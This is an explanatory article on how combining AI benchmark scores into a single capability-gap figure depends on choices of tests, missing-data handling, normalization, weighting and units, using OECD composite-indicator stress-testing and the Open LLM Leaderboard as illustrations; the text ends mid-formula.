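# How Aggregating Benchmark Scores into One Capability Gap Number Can Mislead

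## What goes into a capability gap number

Developers and independent testers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or software bugs. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Each benchmark covers only some of what a model can do, so several organisations combine many scores into a composite index, which gives each model a single number. A capability gap is the difference on such an index between two models, or between the best models of two countries or companies. Newspapers and governments quote capability gaps to say who is ahead in AI and by how much.

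Published estimates of the United States' lead over China in the spring of 2026 differed a good deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the lead at 2.7 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at an average of seven months, and CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing body, put it at about eight months. Fortune (2026), covering the Stanford report, wrote that China had "nearly closed its gap", which does not sound like a lag of eight months.

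The figures need not contradict one another, because each results from a different series of choices. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, sets out ten steps for making an index. A gap between AI models depends mostly on six decisions: which benchmarks to include, how to handle missing scores, how to put scores on a common scale (normalization), how much weight to give each benchmark, how to combine them, and whether to state the result in points, percent or months.

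An invented example shows how much each decision can matter. A leading model scores 98 percent on a mathematics test, 70 percent on a coding test and 40 percent on a puzzle test. A follower scores 94, 50 and 38 percent on the same tests.

### Which tests, and what to do about missing scores

Suppose one model leads another by 4 points, 20 points and 2 points on three tests, and the 20-point lead is in coding. The average gap is 8.7 points. Without the coding test it falls to 3, though the models haven't changed. Coding contributes 20 of the 26 points, so the decision whether to include it largely determines the size of the gap.

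The OECD handbook starts with a theoretical framework, an account of what the index is supposed to measure, and only then turns to data. Indices of AI capability tend to start from whatever results already exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, uses the 38 benchmarks for which Epoch AI had enough results, some from its own test runs and some from outside sources. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it means that "capability" partly reflects what people have found convenient to test.

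Existing results are also incomplete. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. CAISI was missing less data. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model behind the eight-month figure, on only some of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and used those results to estimate a full score of 32 percent.

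Suppose the follower in the example had never taken the coding test. An index-maker could drop the test for both models, which gives a gap of 3, or replace the missing score with the follower's average on the other two tests, 66, which gives 3.3. Counting the missing score as zero, an unreasonable choice that a careless spreadsheet calculation would make, gives 25.3. With the real score, the gap would have been 8.7. The first two methods are sensible, but both underestimate the gap because the follower was weak on the missing test. The OECD handbook also warns that once someone has filled in missing values, users tend to treat the table as complete and overlook the uncertainty in the guesses.

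### Putting scores on a common scale

A 4-point difference between 94% and 98% may not mean the same as one between 50% and 54%, even though percentages look as if they are already on a common scale. Most normalization methods are meant to address this.

One common method, min-max, gives the best model on each test a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the others in between. The results then depend on which other models are included. If the leader scores 98 in mathematics, the follower 94 and the weakest model 50, the follower trails the leader by 4/48, or 0.08. If the index-maker removes the weakest model and the weakest remaining one scored 90, the same follower trails by 4/8, or 0.5. For one of its charts, Stanford HAI instead expresses each year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline, so 105 percent means 5 percent better than the human result. The size of a difference then depends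 on which humans took the test.

Log-odds are the alternative that matters most for AI indices. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A score of 50 percent means even odds and log-odds of zero. The leader's 98 percent in mathematics means odds of 49 to 1; the follower's 94 percent means odds of about 15.7 to 1. In natural logarithms those are 3.89 and 2.75, and the difference is 1.14. Doing the same for each test gives this:

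| Test | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98 | 94 | 4 | 1.14 |
| Coding | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0.85 |
| Puzzles | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Average | 69.3 | 60.7 | 8.7 | 0.69 |

In log-odds, the 4-point gap in mathematics is the largest of the three. Dropping the coding test cuts the average gap in points by almost two-thirds, but it only lowers the average in log-odds from 0.69 to 0.61.

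There is a decent argument for the log-odds column. The leader scores 98 percent in mathematics, and a follower that is also strong could not trail it by 20 points. But the leader fails a third as often, on 2 percent of problems compared with the follower's 6 percent. That is a big difference to someone who plans to run a model unattended on thousands of similar problems, because they will care more about failures than successes.

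Log-odds near the ceiling depend on very few questions. If the mathematics test has 100 questions, the leader missed two. The gap would be 0.72 instead of 1.14 if it had missed three, and 1.84 if it had missed one. One more or one fewer mistake on the coding test would change the coding gap by about 0.05. A perfect score has no finite log-odds, so index-makers must choose an arbitrary way to handle it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes trimming every score to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent before fitting.

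The last few questions may not measure ability either. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, with rates ranging from 2 percent to 42 percent. If the answer key is wrong for two of the hundred mathematics questions, the leader has already solved every valid question, and a model could score 100 only by matching the two wrong answers, which would be a reason to distrust its score.

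A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it hardly separates them. Saturation is common at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models available at a given date. In CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4, all four models compared scored between 90 and 100 percent on the three mathematics contests, but they ranged from 41 to 78 percent on a software test whose tasks CAISI keeps private. A saturated test distorts the average gap differently on the two scales. In points, it pulls the average toward zero because scores on it can't differ by much. Three more mathematics tests like the one in the example would shrink the gap from 8.7 points to 6.3 without any change in the models. In log-odds, it can instead widen the average gap, because a few errors near the maximum score can produce a large difference.

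Neither percentage points nor log-odds give a neutral description of a gap. Percentage points measure how many more of these particular tasks the leader solves. Log-odds come closer to measuring how much better the leader is at this kind of task, but they are fragile in the range where frontier models now score.

### Estimating ability instead of averaging scores

Epoch AI and CAISI both go a step beyond converting scores one by one. They use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, each AI model has one ability θ and each task one difficulty δ, and

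P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The chance of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. A model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 succeeds about 73 percent of the time, and one whose ability exceeds it by 3 succeeds about 95 percent of the time. Because the equation accounts for difficulty, models don't need to have been tested on the same benchmarks, which is much of the method's appeal when four-fifths of the table is empty.

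The equation also relies on the strong assumption that the gap between two models, measured in log-odds of success, is the same on every task. The log-odds are θ − δ, so when two models attempt the same task, δ cancels and the gap is θ₁ − θ₂. In the example, the gaps on the three tests are 1.14, 0.85 and 0.08. No single number matches all three, so the fitting procedure finds the closest one. If the three tests are equally long and the tasks within each are equally hard, the best fit is a gap of about 0.51.

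The fitted gap of 0.51 is lower than the plain average of 0.69 because the procedure gives the mathematics test little influence. This is reasonable, since eight failures between two models carry little information, and it answers much of the worry that the gap is fragile near the ceiling. But the fitted number assumes the same underlying gap on every test, which doesn't hold for these two models. A gap of 0.51 would put the leader ahead by about 2 points in mathematics and 12 each in coding and puzzles, while the actual margins were 20 in coding and 2 in puzzles.

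Epoch AI uses a slightly more complex equation, with a slope for each benchmark that determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The slopes differ a lot. A model needs about 35 more index points of ability to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, one of the tests in Epoch's index, but about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The slopes improve the fit, but each model still gets a single ability value across all benchmarks.

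There is some evidence that ability estimates measure a skill better than raw percentages do. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) followed six language models through their training and checked how well a result on one test predicted a model's rank on another test of the same skill. Estimating ability instead of counting correct answers improved the predictions. The models were fairly small open ones, well below the frontier. Each ability estimate also covered only one benchmark, so the result supports replacing percentages with ability estimates more than it supports using a single ability estimate for all tests.

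### Weights and averages

The average of 8.7 gave every test a third of the weight. The OECD handbook notes that most composite indicators use equal weights, which imply that every component is worth the same and may only disguise the lack of any basis for choosing. The effect of equal weighting also depends on how the index-maker groups the tests. If mathematics and puzzles both count as "reasoning", coding stands alone as "software", and each domain gets half the weight, the gap rises from 8.7 to 11.5. CAISI weights five domains equally, then weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. Applied to the nine benchmarks in its published table for DeepSeek V4, this rule gives the only hacking test three times the weight of any one mathematics contest. That seems defensible only if hacking matters as much as all of mathematics, which is a judgment about the world rather than about statistics.

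Including near-duplicate tests unintentionally shifts the weights, because a skill measured by two tests counts twice. The usual remedy is to give less weight to tests whose scores correlate, but the handbook cautions against doing this mechanically, since two measures can correlate and still capture different things.

Any average also lets strength on one test make up for weakness on another, a property that statisticians call compensability. Suppose a second follower is a specialist that scores 94 in mathematics, 78 in coding and 10 on puzzles. Its average is 60.7, the same as the first follower's, so it also trails the leader by 8.7 points, even though it beats the leader at coding and can hardly do puzzles. A company looking for a coding assistant and a company that needs puzzles solved should draw opposite conclusions from these scores, but both would see the same gap in the index.

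A geometric average, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, is lower when scores are this uneven. The leader gets 65.0, the first follower 56.3 and the specialist 41.9. The gap to the first follower is still 8.7, by coincidence, but the gap to the specialist is now 23. Compensation is harder but still possible. The specialist could make up its deficit with enough points elsewhere, unless it scored zero on a test, which would make its whole average zero. The OECD handbook points out that compensation is ruled out only by a different kind of method, which compares entries test by test and keeps just the order, and so discards the size of every lead.

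Like an average, the one-parameter IRT model is fully compensatory. If two AI models attempt the same tasks with the same weights and solve the same number, it assigns them the same ability, whichever tasks they solve. With three tests of equal length, the two followers would tie.

### Points, percent and months

The last choice is the unit, which confuses readers more than the other choices do. The type of scale determines which statements about a number are meaningful. Most textbooks use the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reprints. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful too. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in Kelvin, also has a true zero, and it makes sense to state a difference as a percentage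 only on this type of scale. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

The OECD handbook shows how the choice of units can change the trend in an index. It combines temperature and humidity for two imaginary countries, after dividing each figure by the leader's. One country's index rises from one year to the next when temperatures are in Celsius, but falls when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. The direction of a trend should not depend on the temperature scale, even though these changes are too small to show in the three decimals the handbook prints.

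Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to treating Stevens's scheme as a rulebook, saying that its users ignore both the criticisms it met from the start and decades of later work in data analysis. For the case here, though, we can look at the formula without using the typology.

Elo-type ratings, which come from chess, turn the results of pairwise contests into numbers. The Arena leaderboard, from which Stanford HAI took its 2.7 percent, applies the idea to people's votes between the answers of two AI models. If one model's rating exceeds another's by d points, the chance that it wins a vote is

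P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In an Elo-type rating system, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 percent, 200 points means 76 percent, and 400 points means 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. If two models are rated 1,500 and 1,450, the first should win 57 percent of votes, and its lead is 3.4 percent of the lower rating. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged but increase that lead to 11 percent. A percentage lead therefore depends mainly on where the scale's zero point was set.

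The same is true of IRT abilities, because the Elo formula is the one-parameter IRT equation with an opponent in place of the task and different units. One unit of natural log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so the 0.51 in the example would be 88 points. Ho and colleagues note that their model fits the data equally well if one adds a constant to all abilities and difficulties, or multiplies them all by some factor and divides the slopes by the same factor. Both the zero and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point difference on that index is half the distance between those two models, but it can't be converted into a percentage difference in capability.

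Percentages of tasks solved do have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful, but one can compare either success rates or failure rates. Over the three tests, the follower solves 12.5 percent fewer tasks than the leader and fails 28 percent more often. Both figures are correct, and a press office could choose which to report.

Expressing the gap in months avoids the problem of the zero and is much easier to picture, which probably explains why months are popular. The lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current score. Calculating it requires the leader's past scores as well as its current one, and the result depends on how fast the leader was improving. Epoch AI puts the pace of the frontier since September 2024 at 14 index points a year, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. But for the gap since January 2026 between the best closed models and open-weight models,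 whose parameters anyone can download, Epoch AI reports an average of 8 points and an average lag of four months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier had recently been rising faster than its longer trend, so the leaders had gained the same number of points in less time. A follower can therefore fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same, or further behind in months while the gap in points stays the same.

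### Why anyone wants one number

Since aggregation can go wrong in so many ways, index-makers could instead publish only the table of scores. The OECD handbook describes, but does not settle, a long-running dispute over this choice. "Aggregators" think a summary can capture something real and that only a summary will get attention from the press and policy-makers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they find any weighting arbitrary.

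People who aggregate AI benchmarks have two arguments for doing so that the makers of country rankings mostly lack. The first is that any single test eventually stops distinguishing between new models. Epoch AI's *Overview* presents its index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, as a way to compare models over periods longer than the useful life of any single benchmark. Old models all score zero on a test that is hard enough for current ones, and current models all get full marks on a test that separated the old ones. Linking tests through the models that took several of them is the only obvious way to track progress over more than a year or two.

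The other argument is that scores on different tests rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports high correlations even between benchmarks from nominally different domains, but does not settle why. There might be a general factor of ability, as IQ is supposed to be in humans, or companies might work on every domain before each release. Whatever the cause, the common factor predicts results outside the index. Ho and colleagues used their ability estimates to predict models' "time horizons", which measure the length of task a model can manage by how long the task takes a human. The estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same exercise.

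That is good evidence that the number is meaningful across the whole field, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025. It is weaker evidence about two models released within a few months of each other. Much of the correlation arises because new models beat old ones at nearly everything. Close rivals share most of that overall improvement, so the differences between them are largely in which tasks each does well. Ho and colleagues found such differences when they compared their model's predictions with actual scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with a single ability scale for all six of their benchmarks than with a separate scale for each.

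Most quoted capability gaps are between close rivals. Epoch AI lists as an open question whether the gap between leading and trailing models is the same across domains. It suggests that developers with fewer resources could concentrate on a few central skills, such as coding, and neglect many less central ones. An index made mostly of tests of those central skills would then understate the gap, and reweighting the tests could not correct this, because the index would not include the tests that would show the difference.

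## How statisticians stress-test country and university rankings

People who build country rankings make much the same decisions as people who build AI indices, and have been making them for longer. The United Nations, for example, has published its Human Development Index since 1990. Anyone who doubts such an index can rebuild it with different choices and check whether the countries stay in the same order.

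Stress-testing is the seventh of ten steps in the OECD handbook, written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The first six steps are to define the concept, select the data, fill in missing values, study how the indicators correlate, normalize them, and weight and combine them. The last three are to break the finished index down into its components, compare it with other measures, and present it to readers.

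Step seven has two parts. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the results spread when the choices vary. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that spread each choice causes. When the handbook appeared in 2008, very few studies of composite indices mentioned this kind of uncertainty. The OECD has since used the handbook's steps for its own composite indices, with a warning that users often misinterpret such indices because they can't see how the indices were made.

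### Rebuilding the Technology Achievement Index

The handbook carries out both analyses on the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001 to compare how well countries create and use technology. The index averages eight indicators with equal weights: patents, royalty receipts, internet access, technology exports, telephones, electricity, years of schooling and university enrolment in science. The original covered 72 countries. The first test used the top 23, which had complete data, and left five choices open:

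- how to normalize: min-max, standardization (which gives every indicator a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one), or raw values;
- which indicators to use: all eight, or any seven of them;
- how to combine them: an arithmetic average, a geometric average, or a pairwise method that checks, for every two countries, which one leads on more of the indicators by weight, and then finds the ranking that agrees best with these contests;
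- how to set weights: experts divide a fixed budget of points, experts compare the indicators two at a time, or each country gets the weights that flatter it most;
- which of 20 experts to follow under the first two of those weighting methods.

A computer randomly picks one option for each choice, calculates the index, ranks the countries and stores the ranks. It repeats this thousands of times, which gives each country a distribution of ranks. The program has to exclude combinations that make no sense, such as averaging patents and years of schooling in their raw units.

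Across the simulations, countries moved an average of almost three places from their original rank. Under some combinations that used the pairwise method, the average move reached nine places. Countries at the top and bottom stayed roughly where they were, and those in the middle moved most.

South Korea, for example, ranks 5th under the arithmetic average, 9th under the pairwise method and 16th under the geometric average, all with equal weights. It had 779 patents per million people, against 187 in Finland, but only a small fraction of Finland's royalty receipts and internet access. Its patents make up for those low scores under an arithmetic average but mostly don't under a geometric one. Belgium moves in the other direction, rising from 14th under the arithmetic average to 9th under the geometric average.

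The handbook concludes that if these options reflect real disagreement among experts about how to build the index, the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement.

### Which choice causes the spread

Sensitivity analysis needs a way to give each choice its share of the spread. The handbook uses Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let Y be the result of interest, such as a country's rank or the gap between two AI models, and let X_i be the i-th choice. The first-order index is

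S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

To calculate S_i, statisticians hold choice i at one option, average Y over everything else that could vary, and repeat this for each of the other options. S_i is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on one option for choice i.

Some choices matter mainly in combination with others, and the first-order index misses this. The total-effect index includes it:

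S_Ti = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y),

where X_~i means all the choices except i. Here one fixes everything else, measures how much Y still varies when only choice i changes, and averages that variance over all settings of the other choices.

The invented AI models from the previous section make a small example. The leader was ahead by 4 points in mathematics, 20 in coding and 2 on puzzles. Suppose that two choices are open: whether to include the coding test, and whether to weight tests equally or to give half the weight to software and half to reasoning. The average gap in points is then:

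| | Equal weight per test | Half the weight per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Coding included | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Coding dropped | 3 | 3 |

If all four cells are equally likely, the variance of the gap is 13.5. The average gap is 10.1 with coding and 3 without it. The variance of those two averages is 12.5, so the first-order index for including coding is 12.5/13.5, or 0.93. The same calculation for the weights gives 0.04. The remaining 0.04 comes from the interaction between the two choices, because the weights matter only if the coding test is in the index. Adding the interaction to each first-order index gives total-effect indices of 0.96 for including coding and 0.07 for the weights.

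First-order indices sum to 1 if the choices don't interact, and to less if they do. The handbook suggests settling the choice with the highest first-order index first, because agreement on it would reduce the uncertainty most. It suggests using the total effect to find choices that don't affect the result, since a choice whose total effect is zero can stay at any option.

For the Technology Achievement Index, the handbook calculated both indices for the average shift in rank. It then ran a second test on all 72 countries, keeping the original index's arithmetic average but also varying how missing values were treated.

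| Choice | First-order, rule open | Total, rule open | First-order, arithmetic only | Total, arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 0.25 | 0.43 | fixed | fixed |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Which expert | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Weighting method | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Normalization | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.02 |
| Missing values | not needed | not needed | <0.01 | <0.01 |

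In the first test, the combining rule had the largest effect on its own. But the first-order indices sum to only 0.50, so about half the variance came from combinations of choices. The Netherlands, for example, did well when a geometric average was combined with weights from the points budget, and badly when the pairwise method was combined with weights from two-at-a-time comparisons. Changing one choice at a time, as most informal robustness checks do, would have missed the effects of these combinations.

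With the arithmetic average fixed, the ranking became much more stable. The indices for experts and weighting methods went up, but they are shares of the remaining variance, so they rise when a large source of variance is removed, even if weights matter no more in absolute terms.

The near-zero figures for normalization and missing values are the ones I would be slowest to carry over to AI.

The normalization methods in these tests only shift and rescale each indicator linearly. Converting percentages to log-odds stretches differences near the ceiling, so it can affect the results far more. Imputation of missing values once produced an unrealistic estimate of 234 patents per million people for Malaysia, but the country's rank hardly depended on it. That is reassuring for a table with some gaps, but much less so for one missing as many values as Epoch AI's.

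### Nominal and effective weights

Even with every choice settled, the weights that an index-maker announces can be a poor guide to what drives the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain this with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration. The dean gives each a nominal weight of one third. If the publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78 percent of the variance of the final rating. (The paper gives 1.6 percent for each of the others. This looks like a slip, because the three shares must sum to 100 percent in this case, and the formula gives 11 percent each.)

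The dean can remove that problem by standardizing the scores, but correlations between them create another. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the final rating is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. Teaching therefore counts almost three times as much as publications, although the formula gives them equal weight.

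Paruolo and colleagues use Karl Pearson's correlation ratio as a general measure of effective weight. This is the same formula as the first-order index, but Y is now the index score, X_i is the score on one indicator, and the variance is across countries or universities instead of across ways of building the index. The ratio is the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if one could hold that indicator fixed. When the index rises in a straight line with the indicator, the ratio equals their squared correlation. The ratios for all the indicators can sum to more than 1, because fixing one of several correlated indicators also narrows the range of the others.

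An older measure from psychometrics divides the covariance between the index and each weighted indicator by the variance of the index. The resulting shares always sum to 1, but some can be negative, and they capture only linear relations.

The table gives the results for the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* and the 2009 Human Development Index. The last column shows the correlation ratios rescaled to sum to 100 percent, apart from rounding, so they are easier to compare with the nominal weights.

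| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **University ranking** | | | |
| Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Survey of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Teacher-student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |
| **Human Development Index** | | | |
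| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |

In the university ranking, the two opinion surveys had half the nominal weight but about 60 percent of the effective weight. The teacher-student ratio, the only indicator of teaching, had less than half the influence that the ranking's makers intended. In the rival ranking from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the effective weights were closer to the intended ones. The nominal weights were 10 or 20 percent, and the rescaled effective weights were all between 14 and 19 percent.

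In the Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the nominal weight of life expectancy but the same influence on the results. The index's four indicators were so strongly correlated (0.74 on average) that each ranked countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

Nominal weights still determine how much a country gains by improving. One more point on the enrolment scale raises the index a third as much as one more point on the life expectancy scale, regardless of how the indicators correlate. An AI developer who wants to raise a model's index score therefore needs to know the nominal weights, while a reader who wants to know what separates the models needs the effective ones.

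Effective weights also depend on which models are compared. Across all models since 2023, the effective weights of benchmarks could look as even as those of the Human Development Index, but in a comparison of two closely matched models, a single test can dominate, as coding does in the invented example.

Index-makers can't always fix the mismatch by adjusting the weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the nominal weights that would give indicators their intended influence in five indices. In four of them, including both university rankings and the 2009 Human Development Index, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a better score on that indicator would lower a country's or university's total. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which gave equal weight to "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World". Holding "Sustainable Use of Resources" fixed would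 have removed about two-thirds of the index's variance, while holding "Sustainable World" fixed would have removed less than a tenth, because some of the index's components were negatively correlated. Nominal weights of 16 percent for "Sustainable Use of Resources" and 41 percent for "Sustainable World" would have given them equal influence.

An indicator can also have a large nominal weight but hardly any effect on the ranking. Telephones and electricity together make up a quarter of the Technology Achievement Index. When the OECD handbook dropped both, 18 of the 23 countries kept their rank and none moved more than two places. A saturated benchmark similarly has little effect in an index that averages percentages, even if its nominal weight is large.

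### The Human Development Index changes its combining rule

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme, which publishes the Human Development Index, replaced its arithmetic average of health, education and income with a geometric one:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

It wanted what it called "imperfect substitutability", so that a country could no longer offset a poor result in one dimension with a good result in another at a constant rate. Under the new formula, the rate depends on the country's scores. For a country with 0.6 on health and 0.2 on income, a small gain in income raises the index three times as much as an equal gain in health. For a country with 0.9 on both, the two gains raise the index equally.

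The argument for the change is that it rewards balance. The OECD handbook points out that a geometric average gives countries more reason to work on their weakest areas, because improvement there raises the index most. But the same property means that where income is the lowest score, the index gives longer lives less weight relative to income than it does in a rich country, which is hard to justify in a measure of human development. A geometric average also depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding the same constant to every country's health score can change the ranking under a geometric average, but not under an arithmetic one.

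Paruolo and colleagues tested the effect of the switch by recalculating the 2010 index with an arithmetic average. They found that the relative influence of the three dimensions stayed the same, since their variances and correlations are similar. This test concerns the balance of the index as a whole, so a country with uneven scores across the dimensions could still move many places, as South Korea did in the Technology Achievement Index.

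The same paper reports that the largest mismatch between nominal and effective weights fell from 0.63 in the 2009 index to 0.07 in the 2010 index. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't show that the new formula reduced the mismatch. The 2009 figure covers four indicators with unequal weights, while the 2010 figure covers three equally weighted dimensions. Literacy and enrolment together made up a third of the index in 2009, so the three dimensions had equal nominal weights in both years.

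### An index that publishes its rank intervals

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) stress-tested their own index, the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI, from a human-rights perspective. The index measures policies and institutions, not how capable a country's models are. Government policy has 60 percent of the weight, enabling conditions such as the rule of law have 30 percent, and civil society has 10 percent.

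An independent audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Of these, 42 combined one of seven normalization methods, one of three sets of weights (the index's own, equal or random) and one of two kinds of average. The other five used only the order of the countries. The published intervals use only the 15 versions with linear normalization and arithmetic averages, and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank.

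| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Germany | 6 | 6–8 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7–19 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

Norway comes first in all of these versions. China's published rank of 42 is close to its best, and South Africa's 77 is close to its worst. The most likely reason is the 60 percent weight on government policy, which helps countries whose policies are stronger than their civil society or institutions. A reader who saw only the published ranks couldn't tell that the two countries' intervals overlap.

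Dropping a single indicator made little difference. Even removing the most influential of the 38 shifted countries by a combined 34 places, or about a quarter of a place each. But in the Technology Achievement Index, which has only eight indicators, leaving one out was among the choices that mattered most. The effect of any one benchmark is therefore a bigger concern in an AI index with nine benchmarks than in one with 41.

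Adeleke and colleagues call these ranges confidence intervals, which can mislead readers because a confidence interval usually describes random error in the data and has a stated probability attached. These ranges instead show how far the rank moves under a particular list of methods, and a longer list could widen them.

Overlapping intervals also don't prove that the order of two countries is in doubt. If one country ranks 5th under one method and 10th under another, while a second ranks 6th and 11th, their intervals overlap almost completely, but the first is ahead under both methods. To test a gap between two AI models, one should therefore calculate the gap under each method and look at the spread of those gaps, instead of comparing the two models' ranges of scores.

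### Which alternatives to admit

The main objection to these stress tests is that any index will look fragile if the tester can change it in any way. Instability is not evidence against an index if it comes from choices that nobody would seriously make. The first test of the Technology Achievement Index is open to this objection because one of its weighting methods gives each country the weights most favourable to it, which is a strange way to compare countries.

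Sobol indices partly reflect the tester's judgment, because they depend on the probability assigned to each option as well as on the options themselves. In the coding-test example, all four cells were equally likely. If the tester gives dropping the test only a one-in-ten chance, the first-order index for that choice falls from 0.93 to 0.71, and the total effect of the weights rises from 0.07 to 0.29.

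A stress test should include only defensible alternatives, and the list of them should be published. The second test in the OECD handbook partly does this. It keeps the arithmetic average fixed, on the grounds that the purpose of an index partly determines how to combine its components, and varies the choices that remain open. For an AI index meant to measure general capability, the list should include both percentage points and log-odds, and several ways of grouping the tests, but not counting a missing score as zero. Dropping coding altogether would be hard to justify, though replacing one coding test with another would be fair.

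Index-makers can abuse this rule too, by calling inconvenient options indefensible. Adeleke and colleagues found that geometric averages changed their ranking most, especially when combined with equal weights, and they left geometric averages out of the published intervals. They did so because AI governance is so new that many countries score zero on many indicators, and zeros sharply lower a geometric average. But someone who thinks good policies can't make up for an absent civil society would want those versions included, and would get wider intervals for some countries. The report lists all 47 versions and explains the exclusion, so that reader can at least see what to dispute.

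A ranking that stays the same under every defensible way of building the index may still measure the wrong thing, and the handbook states plainly that robustness alone doesn't make an index sensible. An index made only of mathematics contests might rank AI models in the same order under any weights and any kind of average, but it would still be a poor guide to which of them can repair software.

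## Changing the weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard

A stress test like the ones for country rankings works best on a full table of scores. Few AI indices have one, but the Open LLM Leaderboard does. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models online, ran the leaderboard from 2023 until early 2025 and tested every model under the same conditions. The table from the second version, which opened in June 2024, has scores for more than 4,500 models on six benchmarks.

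In March 2025 burtenshaw wrote on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead", and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among archived projects. Its models are old and none is near today's frontier, so nothing below shows who leads in AI now. The leaderboard is useful here as a large dataset for testing how new weights change an average.

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the launch post for the second version, describes the six tests:

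- IFEval, on following explicit instructions such as "include keyword x";
- BBH, 23 varied tasks from multistep arithmetic to detecting sarcasm;
- MATH, the hardest problems from a set of high-school competitions;
- GPQA, science questions at PhD level;
- MuSR, murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words;
- MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects with ten options each.

The overall score was a plain average of six tests, so each had a sixth of the nominal weight. Before averaging, Hugging Face rescaled each test so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect score earned 100. Suppose model A scores 0 on a test with free-form answers and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing would earn 50 on the second test, so rescaling turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into 0, and B leads on the rescaled average,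 5 to 2.

Hugging Face acknowledged that rescaling each test so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100 amounts to changing the weights. One extra raw point adds 2 points to the rescaled score on a two-option test, 1.1 on MMLU-Pro and 1 on a test with free-form answers.

### Drawing the weights at random

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, took the scores of 4,576 models and recalculated the ranking under 10,000 random sets of weights. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to pick several positive numbers that sum to 1. The probability density of a set of six weights is proportional to

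(w₁ × w₂ × w₃ × w₄ × w₅ × w₆)^(α − 1).

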